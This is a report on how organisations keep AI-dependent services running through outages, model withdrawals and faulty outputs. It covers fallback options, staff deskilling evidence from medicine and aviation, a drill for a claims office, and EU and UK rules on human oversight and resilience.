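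The government was worried that people could bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow. The National Law Review (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier AI model. The article names no customer that lost a service and deals mainly with what companies should check.

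A legal withdrawal differs from a technical outage because engineers cannot repair it and nobody can say how long it will last. A second copy of the same model on another company's servers does not help either, because the order applies to the model wherever it is hosted. The National Law Review warns that a customer might unknowingly keep sending requests to a suspended model through an intermediary.

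Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most customers had an obvious substitute. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, so few organisations can have rebuilt an important service around it, apart from those whose software automatically adopted the newest model. An insurer that lost a model it had used for two years would face a much harder test.

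Even an easy substitution requires checks. The National Law Review advises companies to confirm first that a replacement complies with their policies, promises to customers, data-handling limits and any industry rules. An insurer that had done those checks in advance could switch in an afternoon, but without them it might be unable to use a working model that was available.

### Running aluminium plants by hand

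Neither event shows what happens when people have to take over the work. One of the best-documented examples of this did not involve AI. On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, encrypting files so that the criminals could demand payment. Hydro cut its plants off from the network, refused to pay, and switched to manual work where it could.

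By the company's own announcements, some of its businesses coped far better than others.

| Part of Hydro | Production after the attack |
|---|---|
| Energy, and bauxite and alumina | Normal |
| Primary aluminium | Close to normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded products (aluminium shaped to order) | About half of capacity in the first days, 70–80% after a week |
| Building systems, a unit of the extrusion business | Almost at a standstill after a week |

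The likely reason is that a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while an extrusion plant makes thousands of different shapes for different customers. Workers who can run a press by hand still need to know what to make, in what dimensions and for whom, and that information was on the computers. According to later accounts of the attack, retired employees came back to help because they remembered how to run the work on paper.

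Hydro estimated that the first week cost it 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales in the extrusion business. It estimated the cost for the first half of the year at 550–650 million kroner, or roughly $65–75 million. The loss would presumably have been greater without the manual work, but Hydro could not measure by how much.

A company that loses only its AI is better off than Hydro was, since it keeps its files, email and payment system. But it could have the same difficulty if only the AI puts certain information together. If the claims AI reads the photographs, finds the right policy and works out the payment, a handler may know how to decide a claim but have none of the information she needs on her screen.

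### What each fallback survives

GitHub's incident reports contain some of the few published figures on switching between models. *Incident with Copilot* (2025) describes an outage during which GitHub stopped using a struggling supplier and sent requests for two Claude models to other companies that hosted them. Only 0.46% of requests for the newer model failed, compared with 7.83% for the older one. A fallback supplier can host the right model but have too little capacity for everyone who needs it.

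When a single model fails, another is often available immediately. On 29 July 2026, up to 21% of Copilot's requests to Fable 5 failed while Copilot's other models kept working, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026). On 1 September, when one ChatGPT model was unavailable, the University of Colorado Boulder's *Service Issue Reported* (2026) told users to pick another OpenAI model. Two days later, switching models would not have helped anyone who could not reach ChatGPT at all.

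The table compares the main options. The starting times assume that the organisation has prepared the fallback and tried it out.

| Fallback | Survives | Does not survive | Time to start | How its decisions may differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on another company's servers | Failure of one host | Withdrawal of the model, or a fault in it | Seconds | Hardly at all, so it repeats the same errors |
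| Another model from the same provider | Withdrawal of one model, or a fault in it | Failure of the whole provider | Seconds to minutes | Somewhat, though it may share blind spots |
| Another provider's model | Failure of one provider | A shared cloud or network failure, or a surge of displaced users | Minutes | Different errors and different confidence scores |
| In-house model | Failure of any outside provider | Failure of the organisation's own computers | Minutes, if hardware is standing by | Often less accurate on hard cases |
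| Fixed rules | Failure of any AI | Failure of the organisation's own computers | Seconds | Predictable but crude, with no answer for unusual cases |
| People | Failure of any AI, and of computers if paper records exist | Too many cases, or lost skills | Minutes for a few cases, weeks for the full volume | They may use facts the AI missed, but they vary |
| Reduced service | Almost anything, for a while | A disruption longer than customers can wait | Minutes | Urgent cases get a decision and the rest wait |

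The fallbacks that start fastest tend to be most like the system they replace. A copy of the same model can take over within seconds and decide the same way as the original. That works well in an outage, but doesn't help if an office stopped the AI because it was misjudging burst pipes. An organisation therefore needs at least two fallbacks, one for when the AI is unavailable and another for when its decisions are wrong.

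A second model can also cause trouble that nobody notices. Suppose two models each decide 1% of claims wrongly, but never the same ones. They will disagree on 2% of claims, about ten a day at the claims office. The overall error rate is unchanged, but a household's claim may succeed or fail depending on which model was running. Any rule that sends claims below a certain confidence score to a handler also needs a new cut-off, because 90% confidence from one model may not mean the same as 90% from another.

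For this reason, the switch to another model should be visible to the people reviewing the decisions. Some products can choose a model automatically. During an outage of the Kimi K3 model in August 2026, GitHub recommended this "Auto" setting as a way to keep working, according to Pingoru (2026). The setting is convenient for a programmer who will test the code anyway, but in a claims office, reviewers could mistake a silent change of model for a sudden change in the claims.

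Work already under way is harder to move to another model than new work. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Johnny Yu says an organisation can keep copies of its prompts and outputs but, as far as he knows, cannot transfer a conversation's state to a different model. An agent halfway through a claim would have to start again. Any fallback needs regular practice, and Ticong suggests taking the main model out of a workflow for a while to see whether staff can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts.

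### Why reviewers cannot simply take over

The claims office's seven reviewers can decide only about a fifth of its claims by hand. This hardly matters in an outage that lasts a morning. But if a withdrawal like the one in June had left the office with no usable model, about 4,600 claims would have been waiting when access returned after 12 full working days. Fixed rules that settled half of all new claims would greatly slow the queue's growth, but it would still grow by 146 claims a day.

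The reviewers could concentrate on the most urgent claims, but they would first have to identify them. Sorting a day's 480 claims at two minutes each takes 16 hours, about a third of the team's working time. A question on the claim form, such as whether the family can still live in the home, would avoid most of this work, but the office has to add it before the outage, when it seems unnecessary.

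Staff may also lack permissions that they never needed as reviewers. They may be able to override a refusal by pressing a button that makes the system pay, but to decide a claim without the system they have to set the amount, authorise the payment and write to the claimant. An insurer that only lets reviewers reverse the AI's decisions has not trained or equipped them for all of this work. While the system is down, more claimants phone to ask what has happened, and the same staff may have to answer them.

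Spare staff are expensive, so few organisations will keep 36 handlers for an office that normally needs seven. A more realistic plan is to decide in advance which claims can wait, which can be settled by a rule, and who from other teams still knows the work. The insurer might also arrange for an outside claims firm to help, though if a failure affects many insurers at once, its competitors will be seeking help from the same firm.

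### Switching the AI back on

An AI provider's notice that a service has recovered is a reason to begin testing it, and the recovery may not last. On 23 July 2026 a network maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's suppliers disrupted OpenAI's services from 7.44 am. They recovered at 11.16 am, but the supplier's automatic defences against hostile traffic then caused a second wave of failures, and the services did not fully recover until about 2.26 pm (OpenAI, 2026). A claims office that had sent its handlers back to other work at 11.16 would have had to recall them. It is safer to keep the fallback running until the service has been stable for an hour or so.

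Yu also recommends checking that the AI's outputs are within expectations after any recovery, because the same input does not always produce the same output. Another analyst, Todd Thiemann, warns in the same ITPro article that after a cyberattack the latest backup may contain data that the attackers corrupted, so the organisation has to confirm that the version it restores is safe.

The claims office could run this test on 100 past claims whose right answers are known, including 20 for burst pipes. If the blindly dependent office had run it on the morning after the frosty Tuesday, the model would have failed most of the burst-pipe claims within minutes, and the office would not have refused another 36 valid claims.

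A named person with the authority to refuse should decide whether to restart the AI. Neither the supplier, which cannot see the claims, nor a manager whose bonus depends on the length of the queue is a good choice. It makes sense to let any experienced handler stop the AI but only one or two people restart it, since an unnecessary stop causes some hours of delay, while a premature restart can send out wrong refusals. The evidence they need depends on why the AI was off. After an outage, a stable service and a passed test may be enough. After a fault, the supplier should also explain what it has corrected, and after a legal withdrawal, a lawyer should confirm that the organisation may use the model again.

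The backlog is the restored AI's riskiest batch of work, because it is large and everyone wants it cleared. The office could let the AI decide 20 of the waiting claims and have a handler review them, which takes two hours, before releasing the rest in stages. It must also remove claims that people have already settled from the backlog. If a request failed at 2 pm and a handler paid the claim at 4 pm, software that automatically repeats failed requests may pay it again the next morning. This is harder with agents, which may have stopped partway through a task. Yu describes the difficulty as undoing an agent's mistakes without undoing the legitimate actions it took at the same time.

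The office then has to review the decisions made during the outage. Tired handlers, crude rules and an unfamiliar model will each have produced different mistakes, so the office should sample each group of decisions separately, starting with refusals because they do the most harm. It could run the restored AI on the same claims and list where its decisions differ. If they differ on 9 of the 94 claims that handlers decided in a day, a second handler should recheck those nine files, again without seeing either decision.

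Catching up on paperwork can continue after the disruption ends. Hydro largely restored production within weeks but postponed its first-quarter results from 30 April to 5 June 2019. The National Law Review advises companies to record when they lost access to a model and what they used instead. An insurer will need such records if a claimant appeals in August against a June refusal, because the system that refused the claim may have been in use for only 19 days.

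## Can staff still do the work? Studies of skill and fallback drills

The claims office's seven reviewers could decide roughly a fifth of its claims without the AI, if they still know how. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave reasons to doubt that people in their position will remember how to do the work.

### Why automation might wear away the skills it depends on

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching provides little practice, so the operator's movements become less well timed and she finds it harder to recall knowledge she seldom uses. An experienced operator may therefore have become inexperienced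 by the time the machine fails.

The operator then faces an unusually hard case, because something has gone wrong with the process and the normal actions may not work. She also has no up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.

Bainbridge also observed that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least practice, so those systems might need the most spending on training.

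If she is right, experienced people who have worked with an AI for a while should do worse without it than if they had never used it. The skills the AI has taken over completely should fade most. Newcomers who learned the job with the AI should do worse alone than those who learned without it.

A before-and-after comparison can't adequately test the first of these predictions, because people and their cases also change for other reasons. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore defines deskilling by comparing the unaided decisions people make after a period of using the algorithm to those they would have made if they had never used it, which few studies come close to measuring.

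### Colonoscopy in Poland, Norway and Japan

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, its use depended on the date, so the same doctors still did many procedures without it. The study compared those procedures with ones from the three months before the AI was introduced.

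The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection fell at all four centres.

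Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, up from 795. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall in detection rates. The researchers could not check whether doctors were hurrying, because they had no record of how long each inspection took. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which could happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

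The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but a less attentive doctor might miss mainly smaller growths. With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, no higher than before the AI was introduced. Either the AI made up for only part of a decline in the doctors' own detection, or something unrelated to AI had reduced detection whether or not the AI was on.

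Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. A change in attention seems more likely, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. The difference matters in an outage because attention might return within days, while a lost skill would need retraining.

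Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether any effect lasts. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors' use of the AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish rates.

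| Doctors | Detection before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. The analysis found no lasting gain after adjusting for which doctors did the procedures, despite their later rate of 36.3%. The adjustment matters because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors showed no significant change, although the result is also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

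Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the doctors were still using the AI on other days. A Japanese study fits this explanation poorly. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), doctors also worked both with and without AI, depending on the room, but their unaided detection did not decline over three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 doctors and that those with high detection rates kept improving. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill.

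One colonoscopy study reported a disputed fall in performance, and two found no fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

### Programmers, students and recruiters

Experiments with people who are still learning show harm more often. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI group was faster by about two minutes out of 25, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which reviewers of AI-written software have to do. The study had only 52 developers, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes, and the quiz tested what they had just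 learned, not skills they had used for years.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an outage. People solved fraction problems with an AI in a sidebar until the AI was removed without warning. They got 71% of the last three problems right, compared with 77% for people who never had the AI. An earlier version found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but it may have screened out more of the weaker participants in the group without AI.

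How people had used the AI mattered more than whether they had it. In the 71% group, those who had mainly asked for answers got 65% right, and those who had asked for hints got 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the drop probably reflects reduced effort more than lost ability. Managers should still expect some drop at the start of an outage.

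AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that one study session raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and that access to AI added about a quarter of that gain. Some of the benefit remained a week later. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reports that the benefit went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts, while students who had the AI write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

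Fan also describes a trial with about 1,000 school students practising mathematics. Students who used ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice performance even more and caused no detectable loss in the exam. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly found that later skill depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

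Evidence from offices is much weaker. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared that they could no longer do parts of their job without AI. One team had used an AI-written scoring guide without checking it and ranked candidates badly. The interviews can't show whether the recruiters' skills had declined.

### What pilots kept and what they lost

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience.

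The pilots' manual flying skills had lasted well. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off, yet when flying that way the group strayed off course in just one of 48 course assignments during the arrival. They missed seven of 48 speed assignments, compared with four on autopilot.

The pilots had much more trouble with the mental tasks that the flight computer normally handles. Without it, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon a landing if the runway is not in sight, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one completed the whole exercise without a navigation error. None had recently practised this older way of navigating.

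The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for faulty instruments. When an altimeter began to give wrong readings, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A claims handler could similarly notice an odd refusal but not open the file to check it.

Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so they could not measure the decline directly. But they cite a 1971 study that trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then retested them. It also found that hand skills held up better than thinking skills. Bainbridge had expected both to deteriorate. Deciding claims is almost entirely thinking, so the pilots' retained hand skills are little reassurance for the claims office.

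At the time of the study, American pilots lost the right to fly on instruments if they went more than six months without practice. A 2013 US Federal Aviation Administration rule, which took full effect in March 2019, now requires airlines to have their pilots use a simulator to practise flying arrivals and departures by hand, recovering from a stall, and coping with unreliable airspeed readings. In Casner's simulator, 15 of the 16 pilots reached the point of a stall warning when given false airspeed readings. The agency's 2022 guidance also encourages airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand on ordinary flights.

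### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A claims handler who last decided a claim unaided three years ago may be slow at first, but a colleague who joined last year may never have done it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, considers losing a skill an easier problem than never learning it, because a test can reveal the decline and the remedy is to bring back the practice that the AI replaced.

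A newcomer has no earlier score to compare with her current one, and her work looks normal as long as the AI is running. Fan points out that the records AI companies collect cover what people produce with AI but not what they could do without it. Experienced colleagues also make any gap in her skills harder to notice, because they take the hard cases and answer questions.

Suppose one experienced handler leaves the claims office each year, and each replacement learns the job with the AI. Without the AI, an experienced handler takes 30 minutes to process a claim and a replacement takes an hour.

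| Years since the AI arrived | Handlers who learned before it | Handlers who learned with it | Claims they could decide in a day without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 94 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 74 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 54 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 47 |

The office could report the same output and decision times in all four rows, and it would discover the difference only in an outage or a drill.

Rebuilding lost skill also takes longer. If a newcomer has to decide 1,000 claims by herself, at an hour each, before she is competent, she needs about seven months of full-time practice. She also needs someone to correct her, and by the seventh year everyone who could do that has left. Norsk Hydro could call on retired employees after its cyberattack only because they had once done the work on paper.

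So far, the evidence that newcomers learn less comes from experiments lasting minutes or months, and nobody has followed a generation of staff through a career with AI.

### What might keep people able to do the work

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion, a sensible one, was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Doctors at the Polish centres were already doing something similar, since they did 47% of procedures without AI after it was introduced. If AI really caused their detection to decline, regular unaided work did not prevent the decline. People may treat a day without AI as an inconvenience to get through, and if so, an office needs to measure how well they work on those days.

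The seven claims handlers could take turns working without the AI, one each week. Each would do this about seven times a year, deciding about 67 claims each time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation for people who oversee AI agents, mainly to protect their attention. No study seems to have examined whether rotation preserves skill, though this would be easy to test.

A claims simulator needs little more than old files with the AI's answers removed. Bainbridge thought that simple simulators could teach basic behaviour and some kinds of fault-finding, but she warned that nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of, so she recommended also teaching general ways of solving problems. The pilots' results support her. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than other pilots when the instruments failed, possibly because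 that training covered only a few familiar faults. Similarly, an office that rehearses burst-pipe claims every year may be no better prepared for a fault in the AI's handling of theft claims.

Planted errors keep reviewers looking for mistakes, but a handler can become good at spotting wrong refusals without being able to work out a payment herself. Bainbridge also warned that if managers artificially increase the number of failures, operators will stop trusting the system. Telling handlers afterwards which errors were planted should limit this loss of trust.

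The experiments with hints suggest letting newcomers attempt each claim before they see the AI's answer. The AI could then comment on their reasoning. Fan cites a trial with 968 people in which an AI assessed and guided participants as they practised empathetic communication. Their scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations. If claims work is similar, the AI could help train newcomers to do the work without it if they ever have to.

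Timed exercises with the AI switched off have the least research behind them. No trial appears to have compared organisations that hold them with those that do not. They are mainly useful as a test, because they also reveal missing permissions, outdated instructions and information that only the AI was compiling.

### A two-day drill for the claims office

Once a year, the office could run a drill from 9 am on a Wednesday to 5 pm on the Thursday, without warning the handlers. The drill would last two working days because that is the longest the office has promised to keep a claimant waiting. The AI would continue to decide claims, but its decisions would go into a locked file and no letters would go out. A named manager could end the drill at any time, and would postpone it if it fell just after a storm.

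About 960 claims arrive over the two days. Simple software settles half of them, and the handlers start on the rest, taking claims for uninhabitable homes first. The office mixes in 40 old claims for which two senior colleagues have already agreed on the right answers. It sets its standards before the drill.

| What the office measures | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Time until a handler completes the first claim, including payment | More than one hour |
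| Urgent claims from Wednesday | Any still undecided at 5 pm on Thursday |
| Claims decided by hand, including the 40 old ones | Fewer than 150, when seven competent people should manage about 188 |
| Accuracy on the 40 old claims | Five or more wrong |
| Return to normal | Any claim paid twice, or any letter that contradicts a handler's decision |

A team that gets 95% of claims right would get five or more of the 40 wrong in only about one drill in 20, compared with about three drills in four for a team that gets 85% right. Forty claims are too few to judge each handler, but the office can combine the results of several drills and compare people who learned the job before the AI was introduced with those who learned it afterwards. If the newer group is much slower or less accurate, the office has a training problem that it would never see in its ordinary figures.

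At 5 pm on Thursday, about 330 claims are still waiting. The office checks a sample of the AI's stored decisions on these claims and releases the rest, so every claimant gets an answer on time. If any part of the drill failed, the office should fix the cause and repeat that part within a month or so.

This drill covers an outage. Another should begin with the AI making wrong decisions, because handlers who do well when the AI is obviously missing may still be slow to turn it off. For example, the organisation could give handlers a batch of old claims with a fault planted in the AI's answers and time how long they take to ask for a stop.

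### When practice means doing the job worse

Practising without AI costs money and may harm the people the service is for. If an AI is better than the staff, the cases they decide without it are more likely to go wrong. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies and reports that doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they didn't. At those rates, doctors who did a tenth of their procedures unaided to stay in practice would miss adenomas in about two more patients in every 1,000. The study found no difference for advanced adenomas, but patients might still reasonably object to being examined without AI so that doctors can practise.

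Claims are easier to practise on because the office can check the decisions before they take effect. In the drill, the handlers decide about 148 new claims. If they are wrong on 5% and the AI on 1%, they will make about six more errors than the AI would have. The AI also decides the same claims in the background, and it will disagree with the handlers on about nine. A second handler can recheck those nine before any letters go out, which should take half a day's work and remove most of the extra errors. A doctor could sometimes do the same by having the AI examine a recording after her own inspection, though the patient may have gone home by then.

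An organisation also needs this practice only for services that have to continue. If one claim in 20 concerns a home that nobody can live in, the office receives 24 such claims a day. Deciding them by hand takes 12 hours, just under two people's time. To allow for holidays and illness, the office might keep four or five people fully able to do this work, and let the other claims wait through a short outage. It would still need outside help in a longer one, like the 19-day withdrawal in June.

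That reply works better when the AI is unavailable than when it is wrong. Someone who reviews the AI's decisions on theft claims has to recognise a bad one, even if the office would never decide theft claims by hand in an outage. She could keep up that skill by spending about two hours a week deciding four claims before she sees the AI's answers.

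## Rules, surveys and audits: what organisations have in place

An insurer might hold such drills because its managers want to know the answer or because a regulator expects it to. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override and stop certain AI systems. Separate EU and UK financial resilience rules require firms to keep important services running through a disruption, and a firm can comply with one set of rules but not the other.

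### Override and stop in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it (current text in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 14*). They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. If a system identifies people from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

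The design must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest goal. The doctors in Pakistan had relevant training, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets rules for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities.

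These duties cover some of the conditions for a working override better than others.

| What a working override needs | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|
| A sign that something is wrong | Overseers can detect anomalies, and the deployer monitors the system |
| Independent access to the facts | Nothing explicit, only that overseers can interpret the output |
| Competence | Competent, trained people |
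| Time | Nothing explicit, though "necessary support" might include it |
| Authority without penalty | Authority, but no protection from reprisals |
| A way to reverse decisions | Overseers can reverse an output, but the deployer has no explicit duty to trace others affected by the same fault |
| A fallback after a stop | Nothing |

Cigna's doctors had the competence and authority that Article 26 requires, but they spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. A lawyer could argue that reviewers with too little time lack the "necessary support" it also requires, but it would be simpler if the article mentioned time.

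The duties also apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Its list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not household insurance claims. An insurer in the EU could therefore use the claims office's AI without having to comply with either article, although data protection law would still give claimants some rights to human intervention.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), postponed that date.

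| System | Date from which Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only once their design changes significantly |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already on the market |

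A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could keep it for years without either article applying. That will depend largely on whether a supplier's routine updates count as significant changes.

The same regulation softened a duty that has applied since February 2025. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. For organisations that want to prepare early, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published advice on Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*.

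### Rules for keeping services running

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman summarise its main provisions: firms must run a programme of resilience tests and report technology incidents in a standard way, and EU supervisors can directly oversee technology suppliers they have designated as critical. DORA also requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function.

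The UK's rules require a firm to identify its important services, set an impact tolerance for each, and test whether it could stay within that tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Since the end of March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances. They can choose how to do this, so an insurer could rely on people, simple software or a second model.

On the frosty Tuesday, the blindly dependent office would have met an impact tolerance measured only in time, but it would have breached Articles 14 and 26, if they had applied, because nobody there could detect or reverse the errors.

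Conversely, an office with seven excellent reviewers and a stop button might satisfy both articles of the AI Act and still miss its two-day limit in a longer outage.

UK firms can add a limit on wrong decisions to their impact tolerances, and other UK rules deal with poor decisions more directly. Since 2023 the Bank of England has had principles for managing model risk, written for banks and not insurers. The Consumer Duty, a set of rules about outcomes for retail customers, applies whether a person or an AI makes the decision.

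Suspending a dangerous AI system, as Article 26 requires, stops the wrong decisions but leaves the deployer with a disruption to manage. The article doesn't cover how to do the work in the meantime. Managers without a fallback will have a strong reason to persuade themselves that the fault isn't serious enough to require suspension, so a firm that prepares well for outages is also more likely to stop a faulty AI in time.

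### The call for AI stress tests

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, listed four areas of AI risk to monitor. Two were dependence on AI suppliers and the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions.

In January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised financial regulators for a "wait and see" approach to AI. Their report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, to run AI-specific stress tests. It also called on the government to bring the major AI and cloud companies under direct supervision by the end of the year.

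The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability rejected that description. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not commit the Bank to a separate one for AI. She described several related pieces of work:

- an analysis of how AI might affect the economy and financial markets, which will inform the Bank's broader stress tests
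- simulations of AI trading agents that all react in the same way
- efforts to include AI scenarios in the financial sector's cyber and operational tests

Only the last of these comes close to testing whether a firm could manage with a faulty or absent AI. An industry taskforce that the Bank supports has published two scenarios for firms to practise, but both concern attackers who use AI. An insurer could do well in either without learning whether its staff can still decide claims without the AI.

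As summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's reply covered its work with industry, its facility for testing new products and its existing rules, but not the proposed stress tests. In October the FCA set out its expectations of firms. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), firms must stress-test their own AI systems, plan for failure, and report significant AI failures and near misses.

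A firm cannot learn from its own test that five insurers all rely on the same outside claims firm or the same second AI supplier. Finding that out would take a joint exercise of the kind the MPs seem to have had in mind.

In April 2026, the Financial Policy Committee thought that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that endangered the financial system, but it warned that the risk could grow quickly. By July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had concluded that recent advances in AI had already increased cyber and operational risks.

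### Which suppliers the regulators can oversee

The UK government has acted on part of the committee's other recommendation. Since January 2025 it has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the financial system's stability or confidence in it. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime* (2026). They covered the UK or European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Five more companies, mostly suppliers of financial data, software and payment services, followed in November, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

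Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, whose services all failed on the morning of 3 September, are not among the nine. The regulators can examine the cloud services that many AI models run on, but they have no equivalent power over these three companies. Their oversight also covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector.

International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* notes that banks and insurers remain responsible for their own contingency planning even when a technology provider has been designated. US guidance from 2023 also holds banks responsible for the risks of using outside suppliers, according to Galletti and Goldman. They doubt that all banks' plans would work in practice. A plan may provide for manual review even though the bank has since cut back the manual process and no longer has enough skilled staff to run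 it at full volume.

### What firms told their supervisors

The best official survey of AI in finance is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Most of the detailed results come from 105 firms that answered the full survey. Legal 500 points out that these results describe the participants and not the whole sector, and that changes in the sample and questions make comparisons with 2024 uncertain.

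Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives the results most relevant to resilience.

| Survey result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Firms already using AI agents | 80% |
| Firms using agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| AI systems supplied by third parties | 39% |
| The same, among systems that matter most to the firm | 53% |
| Share of cloud and computing relationships held by the three largest suppliers | 79% |
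| Share of relationships for access to AI models held by the three largest suppliers | 54% |
| Firms with tested exit plans | "Only a minority" |

If the 2% refers to the 105 full responses, it is about two firms. Most agents only recommend actions, and people decide whether to carry them out. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of firms expected to let agents take actions such as approving customer outcomes or making payments.

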